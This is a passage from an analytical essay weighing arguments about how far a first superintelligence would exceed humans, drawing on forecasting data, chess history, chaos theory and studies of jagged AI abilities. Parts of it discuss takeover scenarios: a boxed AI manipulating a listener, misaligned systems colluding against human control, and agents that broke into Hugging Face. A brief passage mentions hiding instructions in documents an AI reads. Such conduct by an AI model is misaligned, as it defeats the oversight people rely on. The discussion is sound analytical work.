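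Crossings that began later tended to take less time, which favors Yudkowsky's view. But AI Impacts compiled most of these figures in 2020, so a crossing that began in 2012 could be on the list only if it had taken eight years or less. Slower tasks, such as robots' handling of objects, were still unfinished. The roboticist Aaron Dollar had estimated that in twenty years robots had come less than one percent of the way to human level at that task.

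None of these crossings took only months. A single training run can be far quicker. In 2017, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. But people had worked on computer chess for sixty years before they built a program that could do this. A fast run matters for the first superintelligence only if nobody has already built a system near the top of the human range, and many people had built such systems for chess.

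AI took half a century to cross the range of human ability in chess and three years in image recognition. The time therefore depends on the task and on how fast research is moving, and it can't be inferred from the anatomy of human brains. Anyone who applies the claim of a fast crossing to a superintelligence has to argue that general ability will behave more like image recognition than like chess.

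Recent language models provide some support for the view that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people and AI models on one scale of ability, using mostly technical and scientific tests. The best models passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own field in 2025. The Lab expects them to match top performers around October 2027. AI would then have gone from average human to top performer in about five years, after more than six decades of research below that range. The forecast may be too late, since the strongest model in the Lab's data is GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

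The same data support Hofstadter's placement of Einstein. Average humans score 0.55 on the Lab's scale, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. These scores are rough because most groups have only two to four data points. A reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, which would be odd if models had really passed them. The Lab replied that it had measured accuracy on closed-ended tests, where the experts did score lower than the models.

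### The limits of a brain

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book published on AI Impacts' website, lists ten ways in which machines can improve on brains, some of which concern size. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second at most, while light travels at 300 million. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across. An optical computer could be up to 1,500 kilometers across, the size of a dwarf planet.

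A human head is much smaller than 60 centimeters, so slow signals can't be the main limit on brain size. Birth and food are more likely limits, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and an adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A data center has no such constraint on its size, and its operator can buy more electricity.

Size alone doesn't guarantee intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's. Bostrom therefore also bases his case on better design. People see effortlessly because they have neural machinery dedicated to vision, but they rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering and business strategy. A machine with dedicated machinery for programming might take in a large program as easily as a person takes in a face. Its designers could also test one change after another, which nobody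 can do with a living brain.

The strongest of the three claims is that the limit for all possible minds probably isn't just above the smartest human, since that would be a strange coincidence. In chess, which has the longest record, computer ratings rose from 800 to 2902 in 49 years, or about 43 points a year. They then rose by 47 points a year, and the best program had reached 3558 by July 2020. Progress neither stopped nor took off when programs passed the best humans. Draughts does have a ceiling, which programs reached thirteen years after the program Chinook won its title, when researchers worked out how to play without ever losing.

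But the claim is about how far machines can eventually surpass humans, and the first system above human level may be much closer to human level than to that limit. Kaj Sotala defines a machine's hardware advantage as the computing power it has beyond the minimum needed to match a human brain, and nobody knows that minimum. For a brain emulation, Sotala cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. At the low end, one large supercomputer of the early 2020s would be enough, and the rest of the world's computers could run extra copies. At the high end, the first emulation might take up all the world's hardware and still run slowly. AI that doesn't imitate a brain will probably have hardware to spare, because developers already run thousands of copies of today's models.

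### Chimpanzees and the general ability

The argument so far doesn't rule out a system like Savant, which is decades ahead in mathematics but still can't run a shop. The claim about general ability is meant to rule it out, and the main evidence for that claim is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, describes humans as a bit like chimps but substantially smarter, and as controlling the future of life on Earth, including that of the chimps, though it goes on to question the comparison. Yudkowsky used the same comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet.

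The comparison is useful because the human lead is so broad. The same kind of brain can build ships, vaccines and Moon rockets, though evolution never selected for any of these tasks. Some shared ability seems to underlie them all, and a machine with far more of it might be ahead of humans even in fields nobody had trained it for.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the writer Kevin Kelly have objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website. They also accept that more computing hardware may not always produce more intelligence, and that more intelligence may not always produce more power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still outmatch chimpanzees, so a qualitative gap can exist between two minds even if no number expresses it.

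*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* argues that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no sensible way to call either of them smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, insisting that they are equal becomes a little silly.

An AI can be superior to humans without being better at everything, and that seems enough to answer anyone who thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't show that a lead in some skills will spread to the others. An AI could be better than people at two thousand things and worse at two that its opponents know how to exploit, so it matters which skills it lacks as well as how many.

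Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space. The Policy Lab notes that AI models routinely do better on the first kind of question than on the second. To place humans and models on one scale, it had to leave out 8 of 38 tests. With those tests included, average people scored higher than experts, because the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that models found hard, while the experts had taken difficult scientific ones. Models may well have a general ability of their own, but it isn't quite the same as the human one, and the human lead over chimpanzees is weak evidence about how broad the models' ability will be.

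### How much of the human lead is culture

Individual brains may also explain less of that lead than the comparison suggests. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe modern humans as living among artifacts, skills and beliefs that have accumulated over generations and that no individual could produce alone. People have had roughly their present brains for some 200,000 years, but farming for only about 12,000 and writing for about 5,000. For most of that time, humans were much smarter than chimpanzees but had nothing like the control over the planet that people have now, and a person who grew up alone in a forest today wouldn't have it either.

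If culture is what made people dominant, a machine that was only smarter than each individual human would have a smaller advantage than the comparison implies, because it would be competing with everything that eight billion people have learned and built.

Bostrom's 2009 essay contains a reply, although he wasn't answering this objection. He argues that brains produced both complex social organization and the accumulation of knowledge, since every invention and theory had to pass through somebody's mind. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were surrounded by human culture but learned very little of it. Stout and Hecht also tie culture to the brain, tracing it to the hand-eye coordination that humans share with other primates.

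This shows that culture requires a capable brain, but not that a better brain brings power quickly, since humans took nearly 200,000 years to gain it. An AI would not have to wait that long, because it can start by reading what people have written. But part of humans' lead over other animals may come from a step that can only happen once, from hardly accumulating knowledge to accumulating it without limit. People have already taken that step, so an AI couldn't gain the same lead over them that way. It could still accumulate knowledge faster than people do, with copies that share what they learn and never retire. Its lead would then grow over time, at a pace that depends partly on how many slow experiments it needs.

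In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Spanish conquistadors, who became dominant through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning, without any significant difference in brains. This is evidence that small advantages can be enough for one group to dominate another. The example also fits the culture objection, perhaps better than they intended, because it is evidence that a group can overpower another without being smarter, purely because of what its society has accumulated.

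### What the first system would have to be like

Believing that some machine will eventually be decisively superior to humans requires little more than accepting that brains have limits machines don't share and that people will keep improving AI. Titan could still arrive even if AI took decades to cross the human range, one field at a time.

The first superintelligence's margin over humans depends on how much AI improves between one system and the next. On the Policy Lab's scale, average humans and top performers are about four units apart, and the Lab expects models to cover that distance in five years, or 0.8 units a year. If the leading developer released one model a year, the first to pass the best people would be ahead of them by at most 0.8 units, a fifth of the gap between average and top performers. Developers release models more often than that, so the margin would be smaller. It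 could be larger if AI began to speed up its own development.

A fifth of the human range may still be a lot. A committee of experts scores only 0.43 units higher than a single expert on the same scale, so pooling experts adds about as much on these tests as half a year of AI progress. The tests leave out most of what organizations do well, such as running long projects and using money and equipment. But if human teams have as small an advantage in other kinds of work, an AI with even a modest lead over individuals would soon outperform teams too.

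How much the breadth of the first superintelligent AI depends on a general ability varies with the definition of superintelligence. Under Bostrom's 2009 definition, the system would be broadly superior whether its abilities had improved together or one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower bar, which a system with gaps could meet, and only a strong general ability would close those gaps quickly. They don't think people should count on the gaps for safety, since an AI that is strongly superior in one or two respects might already have a decisive advantage.

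## The case for a modest superiority

A machine could be smarter than every human and still get only a little more done. Steve Newman, a software engineer, expects AI to go through such a stage. In the Second Thoughts essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was the newest model, he describes it as the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, by which he means open-ended work such as designing a better AI, not exam questions. Generalist, the imagined system that is slightly better than the best person at everything, would be an intermediate superintelligence.

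Newman wants people to pay more attention to this stage because they could use it to practice managing systems smarter than themselves. An AI might also misbehave badly enough to alarm governments without doing irreparable harm. He expects the stage to last for years, if not decades. His hopes depend on a small lead in intelligence bringing only a limited advantage in results, which his own account of skill gives some reason to doubt.

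### Small differences that multiply

People do a complex task by splitting it into smaller and smaller steps until each is easy enough to do by intuition. In Newman's example, a weak programmer plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long.

Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. You can find how far the fly travels by adding up its ever shorter trips, which takes five steps and a formula for infinite series. A quicker way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the right answer at once. When the questioner assumed he knew the trick, von Neumann said he had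 summed the series. Newman admits that he isn't sure how this affects his theory, but it at least suggests that enough speed can make up for a clumsy plan.

Large projects have many more than two levels. If a worker is better by a factor f at each of k levels, the total advantage is f^k. A system that was 20 percent better at every level would be 1.4 times as productive on a project with two levels, 2.5 times with five, and 6.2 times with ten. Real levels aren't this independent, since a good manager can rescue a bad plan. But if Newman is even roughly right, a system like Generalist could be far ahead of people on the largest projects while only slightly ahead at each level.

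By the same arithmetic, an AI that was 20 percent worse than a person at every level would achieve about a tenth as much on the ten-level project. If its successor were 20 percent better than a person at every level, it would achieve almost sixty times as much as the first AI. Newman thinks this may be why GPT-4 could easily do some tasks that GPT-3 couldn't do at all. He also guesses that practical advantages, such as never getting tired and being easy to copy, might make AI several times more productive than people of equal intelligence.

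The case for a modest superiority therefore needs a reason the multiplication would stop. Newman suggests that it might stop by itself, if problems get so much harder with each step in complexity that humans are already near the practical limit. Computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying numbers and by much less at chess, and when he wrote, they couldn't compete with a competent programmer. The programming example is now out of date. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year. Most of the better arguments for a modest superiority concern limits outside the AI.

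### Work that has to wait for the world

Training a new AI model takes time and a great deal of hardware, however clever the researchers are. Newman couldn't say whether a superintelligent AI would speed up AI development by a factor of three or a thousand. It would be about three if each advance depends on doing a lot of routine work first, but it could be a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in data they already had. He thought it best to prepare for both.

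How much faster an AI could do research than people depends on how many experiments it could skip. Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, and an AI does the thinking six times as fast as people do. If it has to run all the same experiments, it finishes the project only 1.7 times as fast. If it needs half as many, it finishes 3 times as fast, and with a tenth as many, 7.5 times as fast. To finish a thousand times as fast, it would have to cut both the thinking time and the waiting time to about a thousandth.

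Newman accepts that a smarter researcher would get more out of each experiment, and he gives Einstein as an extreme example. He reports that physicists generally think somebody else would eventually have found special relativity, because the evidence for it was there, but that general relativity might have taken much longer without Einstein, because there were few observations it was needed to explain. Reasoning can therefore go well beyond the available data. But astronomers still had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight, and an engineer needs tests as well as theory to build something that works.

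The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument beyond the laboratory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Unlike Newman, they write about AI's effects in general, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They point out that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades. Both learned from experience, but developers could add only a few cars at each stage without endangering people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or organizations, as with drugs and economic policy. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, one organization at a time.

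The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive within months, often without practicing regularly, and some drive acceptably after 10 to 20 hours. It is evidently possible to learn to drive much faster than self-driving cars did. Those cars lacked data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from little experience, and the group sees no reason why AI should remain worse at this than people, or stop at the human level.

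This answer works well for driving, although a teenager learning to drive already has sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. It is less convincing for medicine, because nobody can learn in a month what a drug does to patients over five years. It applies best where the experience already exists and the learner only has to make better use of it. The AI Futures Project mentions that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which a sufficiently efficient learner could learn about people without running new experiments.

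### Predictions that better thinking barely improves

Some things may be unpredictable for any mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that there are limits to what intelligence can do. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until the prediction is useless. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate. The argument covers arbitrarily capable systems, so it would apply to Titan, the imagined system far ahead of humans in every field, as much as to Generalist.

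Pinball shows how little better information helps. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If the uncertainty starts at e and the disks have size D, the prediction becomes useless after about

n = log(D/e) / log 5

bounces. Even if the initial error is the size of an atom, n is only about 12, because twelve fivefold increases multiply the error by 244 million. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces. A machine that merely thought better, using the same measurements and already knowing the physics, would gain nothing at all.

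Heninger and Johnson suspect that something similar applies to people. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much of this chaos carries over to the whole brain. If much of it does, even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a person would respond to everything it said, and precise, long-term manipulation would be difficult. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of story this would rule out, in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation and sets off a chain of events that no human could follow.

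Few real conflicts depend on such a chain. An anonymous reply, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, objects that people live in the same chaotic world and still manage to plan, so chaos can't rule out planning in general. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world and that there is no way around the chaotic parts. Often there is a way around them. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* added that a capable AI would make plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

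Chaos makes the most elaborate takeover stories implausible, but it limits an attacker much less if the attacker can adjust along the way. Pinball is a partial example. A good player beats a bad one without foreseeing twelve bounces, because the flippers allow many small corrections. Similarly, a general who can't predict next month's weather can still pack for rain, and an AI that reacted faster than its opponents might do better in an unpredictable fight than in an orderly one.

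Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that would be useful in such a conflict. They think that in both cases chance causes most of the remaining errors and people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. In 1980, the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. Since then, researchers have identified "superforecasters" with better records and found ways to combine their judgments, and each improvement has raised the supposed limit.

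A LessWrong critique, *AI is not normal technology*, describes these predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The forecasting prediction does look doubtful, and it is easy to test. The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor object that existing studies ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, but no responsible researcher would let an AI try to persuade people to ruin themselves. An AI seeking people's help might not need that kind of persuasion, since it could offer to pay them.

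### Organizations with AI of their own

A lead over the best individual matters less if the opponent is an organization. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is about the first systems to pass humans, which Grace defines as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. She estimates that anyone who expects a single mind somewhat smarter than a person to produce still better weapons is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

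Grace allows an exception for work that depends on a few exceptional people. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but society as a whole can't solve a ten. The first AI to solve a ten then surpasses everyone at once, though it is only mildly better than the best mathematician. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be an example, though a human mathematician also worked on it. Humans also lose their advantage in numbers if the AI's owner can run a hundred thousand copies that work well together, and Grace accepts that a large set of such systems could make great progress.

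People can also use AI themselves. Grace gives the example of an AI artist, which would easily have outpaced human artists in 2015 but might have had almost no advantage in speed by late 2022, when people had image generators. If every new ability also becomes available as a tool, an AI that acts on its own may never be far ahead of people who use the tools. It would still have some advantages, since it would have its final goal in view at every step and wouldn't lose time passing work between a person and a tool. Grace thinks the time saved matters mainly for quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, for example, but anyone making a large financial decision can take the time to get out a calculator.

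Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. The AI Futures Project replies by citing a 2017 spoof paper that used similar reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train.

Chess seems a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. They concede that in a team of one human and one chess program, the human can hardly do better than defer to the program, which makes "people with AI" little different from the AI alone. They expect such cases to remain rare because few real tasks depend on superhuman speed, and where one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. But if an AI also had better judgment about which plan to follow, its human partner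 would again do best to agree with it, even on tasks that don't depend on speed.

Grace also argues that intelligence is only one source of power. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty are others, and an AI may start with none of them. Its owners would receive the income from its work, and employers might prefer a slightly worse worker whose motives they understood. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is weak evidence about AI, because a clever employee can't make a thousand copies of himself or work without rest at a hundred times normal speed. The point about rights and trust is stronger, at least while people remain suspicious and the AI can't get what it needs by theft. Grace still considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly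 likely.

### How much depends on institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for claiming that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. They separate the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through the economy. Electricity's productivity gains took almost forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

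Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a newer version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organization called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit the speed of its effects more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, while clinical trials still take years. They go on to ask whether computer simulations or different regulations could shorten the trials. If so, people can choose to relax the limit, and an AI that was good at politics might persuade them to.

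Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how soon AI will change society, and it leaves open how capable the first superintelligence would be. Hospitals and factories might take decades to make use of a system like Titan, and it could still win a war in the meantime. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because so much about it is secret. This is reasonable for an essay on the economy, but it means their conclusions are of little use in judging the field where a decisive superiority would be most dangerous. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, contrasts their forecast of gradual economic growth with the *AI 2027* forecast of radical transformation within a decade.

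The AI Futures Project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. It argues that cautious hospitals won't set the pace if AI companies, governments and armies move first, and that AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised a similar objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. She said that a single reckless or malicious user could cause the first disaster, even though AI can't replace the last human worker until the most conservative employer adopts it. Narayanan replied that the rest of the world would feel the effects gradually whatever happened inside AI companies. He agreed that his views would change substantially if AI companies let their own systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

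Williams broadly sympathizes with the skeptics but finds none of their arguments conclusive. He thinks they show at most that superintelligence will arrive later and be more uneven and less powerful than its prophets expect. His assessment seems fair for the arguments about experiments and institutions, which would delay a decisive superiority without preventing it.

### Whether the tools would stay loyal

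An organization with its own AI is a strong opponent only if that AI works for it. Cotra imagines companies that have to leave their strategy to AI to compete, because all of their rivals have done so. Their human chief executives are in charge only on paper. Narayanan thinks the world is headed that way, over decades, but isn't sure this is dangerous. He compares it to the internet, which no company could now do without.

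Unlike the internet, however, an AI might have aims of its own. If AI systems are systematically misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend, Cotra worries that they could work together against human control. People couldn't then count on some of them to keep the others in check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organized themselves, though there is no sign that they wanted to escape human control in general. A ministry that defended itself with copies of the model attacking it would be in a poor position, and if its staff had forgotten how to do the work, it might be weaker than before it had any AI.

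Organizations could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, keeping some human experts in practice, and giving each system access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limiting access this way, along with audits, monitoring, and automatic cutoffs that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls can work while AI is close to human level, and considers them invaluable for gaining time, but doesn't expect that period to last long.

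## The case for an uneven superiority

The cases for decisive and for modest superiority both assume that AI will at some point be about as capable as people, but they differ over what happens next. Some researchers doubt that such a point will come, because machines gain abilities in a different order from people. Asking when AI will surpass humans is then a bit like asking when a child overtakes its parents, since the child may beat them at video games at ten and still be worse at filling in tax forms at thirty.

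In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner compared AI models with her three-year-old daughter. A year earlier, the best models could answer about half the questions on a doctoral-level science test, but they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner thought her daughter could probably count the crossings within a year but was nowhere near answering the science questions.

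AI's uneven abilities predate language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers needed much less computation for high-level reasoning than for basic perception.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a name that comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Some consultants used GPT-4, some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts, and the rest worked without AI. On 18 tasks involved in developing and selling a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the work than those without AI and were about 25 percent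 faster. Graders rated the quality of their work about 32 percent higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

In another task, which looked like a normal part of the same job, the consultants had to choose a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 missed a subtle clue in the notes. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used it after the introduction to prompting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the tasks that GPT-4 helped with and those it made worse a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can be on opposite sides of it.

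The team chose the brand task because it expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. It also measured people using AI, and much of the harm came from consultants who trusted a wrong answer. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the finding most likely to last is that experienced professionals couldn't tell which tasks in their own field the AI could do well.

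Researchers have since found other kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain tests, and in which accuracy fell when a model took more reasoning steps. It also suggests combining different models so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. Savant, the imagined mathematician that can't run a shop, would be one. Schneider contrasts these systems with "strict AGI", an AI whose abilities match those of a normal human. Chatbots can already write a ten-page paper in seconds, so they would have to be "dumbed down" to become strict AGIs, which no developer has a reason to do. She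 concludes that AI could reach superintelligence without ever being at the human level, and that people who wait for a humanlike AI as a warning may overlook the systems that already exist.

Schneider's conclusion depends on how strictly AGI is defined. If an AGI only has to be *at least* as good as a typical person at most tasks, nobody needs to remove any of its abilities, and there could well be a first AGI. Her argument rules out only a close match between human and machine abilities.

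In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so there is no single human level for an AI to pass. This is a stronger claim than that an AI could pass the human level without resembling a person. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count them or decide how much each should matter, so two equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores.

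Suppose Savant scores 300 in mathematics and 30 in shopkeeping, and a person scores 100 in both. If mathematics counts for half the total, Savant gets 165 and is well ahead. If mathematics counts for a fifth, Savant gets 84 and is behind. Neither weighting is wrong, so there may be no fact about which of the two is smarter.

Because Titan would be better than people at everything, it would outscore them however the abilities were weighted. There would also be a last day on which people were still better at something, even if it came long after AI had changed the rest of the world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore need a separate reason to doubt that a system like Titan will arrive. They argue that AI is built so differently from a brain that people will probably keep some advantages. This argument seems to me the weaker half of their case.

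The difference in design between an AI and a brain explains why the AI's weak spots are in odd places, but not why they have to stay below the human level. A pocket calculator also works nothing like a brain, and people have no advantage over it in arithmetic.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from other fields, take a more moderate position. They agree that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they still think there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

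Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more persuasive when they argue that silly mistakes don't prove a lack of general intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier label a photograph as something else entirely by altering it too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, although critics had taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence. The screenwriter John August's (2026) finding that leading models are terrible at jigsaw puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how good they are at anything else. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what a model can do outside such tests.

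### Four reasons why machines learn in a different order

Toner gives four causes of jaggedness, and expects all of them to last for some time.

Some results are easier to check than others. If a computer can quickly tell whether an answer is right, developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever works. This is why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer, which involves coordinating camps, dates, reviews and what the child's friends are doing. The task isn't intellectually difficult, but it's hard to turn into a score that a model could train on.

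The second cause is that much of what a worker needs to know isn't written down. A programmer's code is already text, so a model can read all of it. Toner contrasts programming with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University, and who has to use several clumsy websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call to get an exception. A brilliant new employee would also be lost in the first week, so this gap has more to do with access than with ability. An AI might close it by staying in the job, if it could remember what it learned.

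Third, some tasks involve an opponent. Nobody is trying to sabotage the AI that a scientist uses to analyze data, but an army's enemy has a strong reason to make the army's AI fail, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the AI will read. Models have become harder to trick in this way, but a determined attacker can still do it. An AI that tried to take power from people would likewise have many clever opponents looking for its weak spots.

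Finally, some work is physical, and it can be hard to separate from cognitive work. Robots can already mix certain powders and liquids and measure the properties of the result. Toner's husband is a chemist whose research involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite work, and building another. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, which a common definition would count as purely cognitive work. But that advice depends on decades of handling equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing as well without that experience.

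Developers' priorities also affect where the gaps are. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget, in which effort spent on one ability is unavailable for others unless the abilities are similar enough that training one also improves another.

### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

One experiment is small enough to show exactly how a gap arises. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model only on the 15 puzzle, where a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols in each sentence describe the starting board, including the empty square. Each later symbol names the next tile to move, and a period marks the end.

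Bhatia generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the solutions. At first it made random moves, most of them impossible. After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with the same moves as the conventional program. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because the training data covered only about one in ten million of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements.

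Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that was stuck, and lost. It also lost on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a period. The model was confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of over 97 percent.

This happened because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably didn't include any. The model was nearly perfect on the hard boards it was trained on and got worse as the boards became easier, which is the reverse of how people learn.

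Every successful solution passes through a board that is one move from solved, so the model had made the correct last move thousands of times, but always at the end of a long game. It seems to have learned how the conventional program's solutions continue, without learning a general method that also works when the board is nearly solved at the start.

Commercial models train on far more varied data, so this experiment can't show where their weak spots are. Adding a few thousand easy boards to the training data would presumably have fixed the problem. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post about models from early 2025, accepts that training could fix any single failure of this kind. It argues that the failures are still a bad sign for problems nobody has trained the models on, because everything else the models had learned wasn't enough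 for such simple tasks.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a similar concern in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small, which doesn't affect the answer. In 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one.

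Developers can find and fill a few large gaps in an AI's abilities one at a time. But if the AI has countless small gaps because it generalizes badly, developers and adversaries will keep finding new ones.

### One weak step in ten

A single gap can spoil a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that does nine of the steps with 99.9 percent reliability and the tenth with 50 percent will succeed with probability

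0.999⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.496

or about half the time. A person who does every step with 98 percent reliability succeeds 82 percent of the time, despite making twenty times as many mistakes as the AI on the first nine steps. Making those nine steps perfect would raise the AI's success rate only from 49.6 to 50 percent.

Fixing the tenth step would raise it to 99 percent. The change is even more abrupt if the weak step hardly ever works. The table shows three releases of an imaginary AI, with the same person for comparison.

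| Worker | Each of nine steps | Tenth step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first release | 90% | 1% | 0.4% |
| AI, second release | 99.9% | 1% | 1% |
| AI, third release | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Person | 98% | 98% | 82% |

Between the first two releases, the AI's error rate on most of the job falls by a factor of a hundred, but the AI is still useless to an employer. One release later, it does the job better than the person. Someone who tracked only whether the AI could do the job would have had almost no warning.

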